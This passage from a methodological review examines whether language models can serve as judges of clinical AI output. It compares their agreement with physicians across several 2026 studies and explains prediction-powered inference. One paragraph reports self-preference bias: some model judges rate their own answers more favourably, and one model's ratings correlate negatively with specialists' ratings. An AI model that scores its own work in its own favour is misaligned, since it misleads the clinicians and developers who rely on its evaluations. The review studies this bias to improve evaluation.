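The main objection to publishing the spread of reviewers' scores is that a decision needs one answer. A hospital has to decide whether to use a graph in teaching, and a developer has to decide whether to release a model. Publishing the spread leaves that choice to someone who may know less about the graphs than the reviewers. It can also give disagreement too much weight, because a 3–2 split may come from a misread sentence rather than a real difference of opinion.

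These positions are compatible if the team fixes its decision rule before scoring and publishes both the verdict and the individual scores. The rule should reflect how bad each kind of mistake is. If missing a wrong edge is ten times as bad as rechecking a good one, the team should recheck any edge with more than a 1 in 11 chance (about 9%) of being wrong. The edge that two generalists accepted and the specialist rejected has a 48% chance of being wrong, so the team should recheck it.

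With small panels, it is better to publish the actual verdicts than percentages. "Two of three physicians accepted this edge" is accurate, while "67% of physicians accept this edge" implies a finding about the whole profession, which three people can't support. The scores should also include a code for each reviewer and show any changes after discussion. Without the codes, nobody could later correct for differences in reviewers' severity or tell whether the same person dissented every time.

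## Tests of language models as additional reviewers

Most methods for combining scores work best with several reviewers, but recruiting physicians is slow and expensive. A language model that scores another model's output, called a model judge, could serve as one or more of the reviewers. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026) needed more than 10,000 scores to compare ten models on 300 hospital cases, and its specialist panels cost about $40 per case. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that model judges could extend evaluation to a larger scale but should not replace clinicians.

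### A fair comparison with physicians

A language model judge can't agree with every physician when physicians disagree with each other, as they did on 22.5% of HealthBench cases. Researchers therefore usually ask whether the judge agrees with physicians as much as physicians agree with each other. The answer depends on how they measure both kinds of agreement.

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender et al., 2026), ten physicians marked five models' answers to 200 fill-in-the-gap exam questions. The average kappa between two physicians was 0.612. The average between each physician and the majority verdict of the other nine was higher, at 0.709, because a majority verdict contains less random error than one person's.

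The best of nine judges, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.694 against the majority verdict of all ten physicians, and GPT-5.4 Mini reached 0.616. The fair comparison is with 0.709, which puts Gemini 3 Flash about level with a physician (95% confidence interval 0.619 to 0.754) and GPT-5.4 Mini clearly lower. Both models would look better than a physician if compared with 0.612 instead.

A loose definition of agreement can make a judge look better than it is, as it did with the fertility specialists. *MedCaseAgent* (2026) compared a judge with clinicians on 30 pairs of assessments from ten cases, and counted scores up to two points apart on a 10-point scale as agreement. The paper also reports weighted kappa and ICC, which are safer measures.

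### Five clinical tasks

*Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,217 physician scores from seven earlier studies and tested judges on five tasks. It counted two scores as agreeing if they differed by no more than one point on a 0–5 scale, or by no more than 10% of the maximum score on other scales.

| What physicians scored | Physicians with each other | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 | PrecepTron |
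|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses for difficult published cases | 92% | 74% | 83% | 87% | 92% |
| Diagnostic reasoning | 67% | 28% | 68% | 30% | 61% |
| Management decisions | 95% | 84% | 80% | 71% | 80% |
| Consultation notes | 77% | 82% | 78% | 75% | 81% |
| Emergency diagnoses | 88% | 91% | 86% | 87% | 91% |

No judge matched the physicians on all five tasks. The comparison favours the judges, because Buckley and colleagues compared them with a reconciled or average physician score where one existed, but compared the physicians with each other.

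The diagnostic reasoning task is the closest to a reasoning graph because its rubric gives points for evidence that supports or opposes each diagnosis. Gemini's 68% was close to the physicians' 67%, but its weighted kappa was lower (0.80 against 0.92), so its misses were probably larger. The test's 185 answers came from only four cases.

PrecepTron is a smaller open model that Buckley and colleagues trained further on physicians' scores for 2 to 46 cases per task. This raised its agreement with physicians by 4 to 15 percentage points. On diagnostic reasoning, 93 scored answers to two cases were enough to raise agreement from 46% to 61%. Putting five scored examples in the prompt was less reliable, and lowered agreement on consultation notes from 76% to 67%. On the emergency cases, training raised agreement but lowered weighted kappa from 0.68 to 0.60.

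Buckley and colleagues acknowledge that PrecepTron learns both the standards and the biases of its panel. In one case, it gave a list of thyroid disease and two heart rhythm disorders the top score, which is reserved for lists that contain the correct diagnosis. The patient had an abnormal passage between the oesophagus and the sac around the heart. The researchers call the score borderline and suggest it may reflect lenient physician grading, but the score looks like a plain mistake.

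### Three models and a second human panel

In Bassett and colleagues' study, pairs of specialists at a South African hospital agreed on a diagnosis for each case and then scored one AI diagnosis from 1 to 5 on four qualities. Other specialists rescored 30 of these AI diagnoses. A "jury" of Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 scored all the AI diagnoses, and the researchers averaged the three models' scores.

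*Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?* (Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues, 2026) reports how closely the jury's and the rescoring panels' rankings of the diagnoses matched the original panels' rankings. The table gives the rank correlations.

| Quality | Jury, up to 330 diagnoses | Rescoring panels, 30 diagnoses | 95% interval for rescoring panels | Jury's lead on the same 30 |
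|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.07 to 0.67 | 0.12 |
| List of alternatives | 0.52 | 0.11 | −0.25 to 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Clinical reasoning | 0.66 | 0.31 | −0.11 to 0.61 | 0.40 |
| Patient safety | 0.52 | 0.29 | −0.09 to 0.59 | 0.20 |

The last column is the fairest comparison because the other columns use different samples. When Rouillard and colleagues repeatedly resampled the 30 diagnoses, the jury led on clinical reasoning in 99.7% of resamples, but on the other qualities in only 76% to 90%. Its lead on clinical reasoning is therefore fairly convincing, but its leads on the other qualities could be due to chance.

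The jury's advantage mostly disappears with weighted kappa, which also penalises differences in strictness. On the same 30 diagnoses, the jury's kappa was between 0.05 lower and 0.17 higher than the rescoring panels'. The jury scored about a point lower than the original panels on average, and gave the same score as them less often than the rescoring panels did.

Rouillard and colleagues corrected this strictness with isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve that converts the judges' scores to the human scale. They fitted the curves to 330 human scores, and Bassett and colleagues applied them to about 3,000 more AI diagnoses. As with human reviewers, this method corrects only differences in severity.

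### Agreement with a panel that may be wrong

A language model that agrees closely with physicians can also repeat their errors. Bassett and colleagues asked their most senior specialists to rediagnose 20 cases in which the AI models and the original panels disagreed most. Nine of the ten AI models scored higher than the original panels when measured against the new diagnoses.

This is only suggestive, because the cases were few and unusual, the senior specialists could see both sides' diagnoses, and the jury did the scoring. But if the senior specialists were right, a judge that always agreed with the original panels would have marked down correct diagnoses.

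Judges can also agree because they all follow the same bad instruction. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) warns that a judge will flag legitimate medical inferences if its prompt treats every claim missing from the source as a hallucination. Judges can miss errors too. *BrainTRACE*'s judge caught only about half of the critical ones.

### Why three judges may count as little more than one

Judges often make the same mistakes, so the correction for edges from the same graph applies to them too. If the judges are equally accurate and any two judges' errors have a correlation of 0.6, three judges provide as much information as 1.4 independent ones, and ten provide as much as 1.6. Adding more judges can't raise this number above 1/0.6, or about 1.7.

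In Rouillard and colleagues' results, the judges' errors coincided more often than chance would predict. The reported percentages imply that the original panels rated 95 diagnoses as dangerous. The three judges scored 5, 7 and 3 of these at least three points safer. If their errors were independent, two or more judges would be expected to make this error on fewer than one diagnosis, but they did so on five. Some of these disagreements were not the judges' fault, however. In one, the human panel marked a diagnosis down for omitting tuberculosis, although the diagnosis included it.

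Larger panels did little better in the other studies. Philipp and colleagues tried every panel of one, three, five or seven judges from a pool of seven. The best panel had a kappa of 0.6947, compared with 0.6936 for Gemini 3 Flash alone, even though they chose that panel using the same questions they measured it on.

Averaging judges' scores can even reduce agreement with experts. On Buckley and colleagues' diagnostic reasoning task, the average of three judges (Gemini, GPT-5 and Claude) agreed with physicians on 44% of answers, while Gemini alone agreed on 68%. Physicians and Gemini both gave an average of 74% of full marks, but GPT-5 gave 59% and Claude 57%. This pulled the three judges' average down to about 63%, 11 points below the physicians' average, when scores had to be within 10 points to count as agreement.

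Some judges also favour their own answers. In Philipp and colleagues' study, four of five judges marked their own answers correct 8 to 16 percentage points more often than judges from other model families did. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), GPT-5.5 preferred its own answers so strongly that its ratings correlated at −0.20 with specialists' ratings, compared with 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8. Buckley and colleagues and Rouillard and colleagues tested for this bias and found no systematic effect. A team therefore has to test its own judge or choose one from a model family it isn't evaluating.

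Language-model judges rarely decline to judge an answer. In Philipp and colleagues' study, the median share of answers that physicians declined to mark rose from 2.7% to 13.7% as questions became harder. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, the two judges closest to the physicians, never declined. A "cannot judge" option would therefore do little to identify the verdicts that a physician should recheck.

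### A rubric for each patient

A detailed rubric can change a judge's scores more than the choice of judge does. In *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making*, Baek, Hur and Kim (2026) had four open models recommend diabetes treatment for 16 invented patients. The models wrote some recommendations with reference documents meant to improve quality, and others without. The same four models then scored all the recommendations on seven questions, such as whether the dose was right.

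In one condition, the judges received a list of points that a good recommendation for that patient should cover, and scored each point 0, 1 or 2. In the other, they gave a score from 0 to 100 without the list. The experiment had 82,944 scoring sessions.

| | Without the patient's rubric | With the patient's rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Average score on the seven questions | 74 to 78 | 27 to 66 |
| Lead of recommendations written with documents | 10 to 17 points | 20 to 72 points |

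The rubric also changed which models looked best. Recommendations by Gemma-4 scored higher than those by Qwen-3.5 without the rubric and lower with it.

Baek and colleagues conclude that judges need a rubric to distinguish good recommendations from weak ones. The larger gap supports this, but the judges with the rubric also used a different scoring method, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the rubric from that of the scoring method. The documents helped the models cover points that earned credit under the rubric, which may exaggerate the gap. One judge, Nemotron, also became less consistent, with the standard deviation across repeated runs rising from 5.7 to 12.6 points. The study did not compare the judges' scores with clinicians' scores, so it doesn't show that the rubric made the judges more accurate.

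### Prediction-powered inference

A team can use a judge without trusting it, if a physician checks a random sample of its work. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the sample to correct the judge's average. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula that, in words, is

estimate = judge's average on the large set − average of (judge's verdict − physician's verdict) on the small set

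Suppose a language model judge rejects 760 of 2,000 edges, or 38%. The judge and a physician also both check another 200 edges. They both reject 56, the judge alone rejects 16 and the physician alone rejects 4, so the judge rejects 72 (36%) and the physician 60 (30%). The judge is therefore 6 percentage points too strict, and subtracting this from 38% gives a corrected rejection rate of 32%.

The variance of the estimate has two parts:

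variance = p(1 − p) / n + D / m

Here p is the share of the n edges in the large set that the judge rejects, D is the variance of the difference between the two verdicts, and m is the number of edges in the small set. In the example, the variance is 0.38 × 0.62 / 2,000 + 0.0964 / 200, or 0.0006. That gives a margin of error of 4.8 percentage points, compared with 6.4 for the physician's 200 verdicts alone. The physician would have had to check about 350 edges to be as precise without the judge.

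The gain can disappear when errors are rare. In both columns below, the judge and the physician agree on 180 of 200 edges, and the judge also scores 2,000 other edges.

| | Many wrong edges | Few wrong edges |
|---|---|---|
| Physician rejects | 60 of 200 | 4 of 200 |
| Judge rejects | 72 of 200 | 20 of 200 |
| Margin of error, physician alone | ±6.4 points | ±1.9 points |
| Margin of error, physician and judge | ±4.8 points | ±4.4 points |

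When few edges are wrong, using the judge more than doubles the margin of error, because its false alarms add more noise than its extra verdicts remove. Patel's graphs, with 1.6% of edges rejected, are an example. A later version of the method, PPI++, gives the judge less weight when its scores don't help.

The physician and the judge also need to score the same kind of unit. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) points out that the standard method fails when people label single documents but the final measure is calculated for a whole search query. A team that wants to estimate the share of graphs without a serious error would have the same problem if its physicians checked scattered edges. The simplest solution is for the physicians to check every edge in a random sample of graphs, and for the team to apply the formula to whole graphs.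 This also avoids the assumption, made in the margins above, that edges from the same graph are independent.

The correction removes the judge's bias relative to the physician but keeps the physician's own bias. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), which describes a related correction, assumes that human reviewers agree or have already settled their disagreements. If Jafari and colleagues had corrected a judge with Psychiatrist C's scores for boundaries, the replies would have looked much worse than if they had used Psychiatrist A's.

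None of the clinical studies described here used prediction-powered inference. Rouillard and colleagues' curves are similar in that they use a small set of human scores to correct a much larger set of model scores. In *AI CONSILIUM*, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) calibrated a judge on 110 physician-rated cases and then used it to score 3,040 reports on 190 other cases. Prediction-powered inference would have let either team check a random sample of the new scores and include the correction's uncertainty in its margin of error.

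### Judges and graph edges

The evidence for using language models as judges is strongest on narrow questions about what a text contains. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) used GPT-5.1 for tasks such as extracting the diagnoses from an answer and finding a diagnosis's position in a list. When a clinician checked the results, precision was at least 0.95 and recall at least 0.96 on every task. Checking whether a text states an edge is a similar task, but causal edges may be harder to check, since the model that Oren and colleagues used for this often reported links that were not in the specification.

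None of these studies tested whether a judge can tell if a reasoning graph's edges are medically true or notice what the graph omits. The nearest substitute is Buckley and colleagues' diagnostic reasoning task, on which the three leading judges' agreement with physicians ranged from 28% to 68%. A direct test would have several physicians and several judges score the same graphs, some with planted errors, and compare each physician and each judge with the majority of the remaining physicians. The planted errors would show whether a judge that agrees with physicians also finds the faults they miss.
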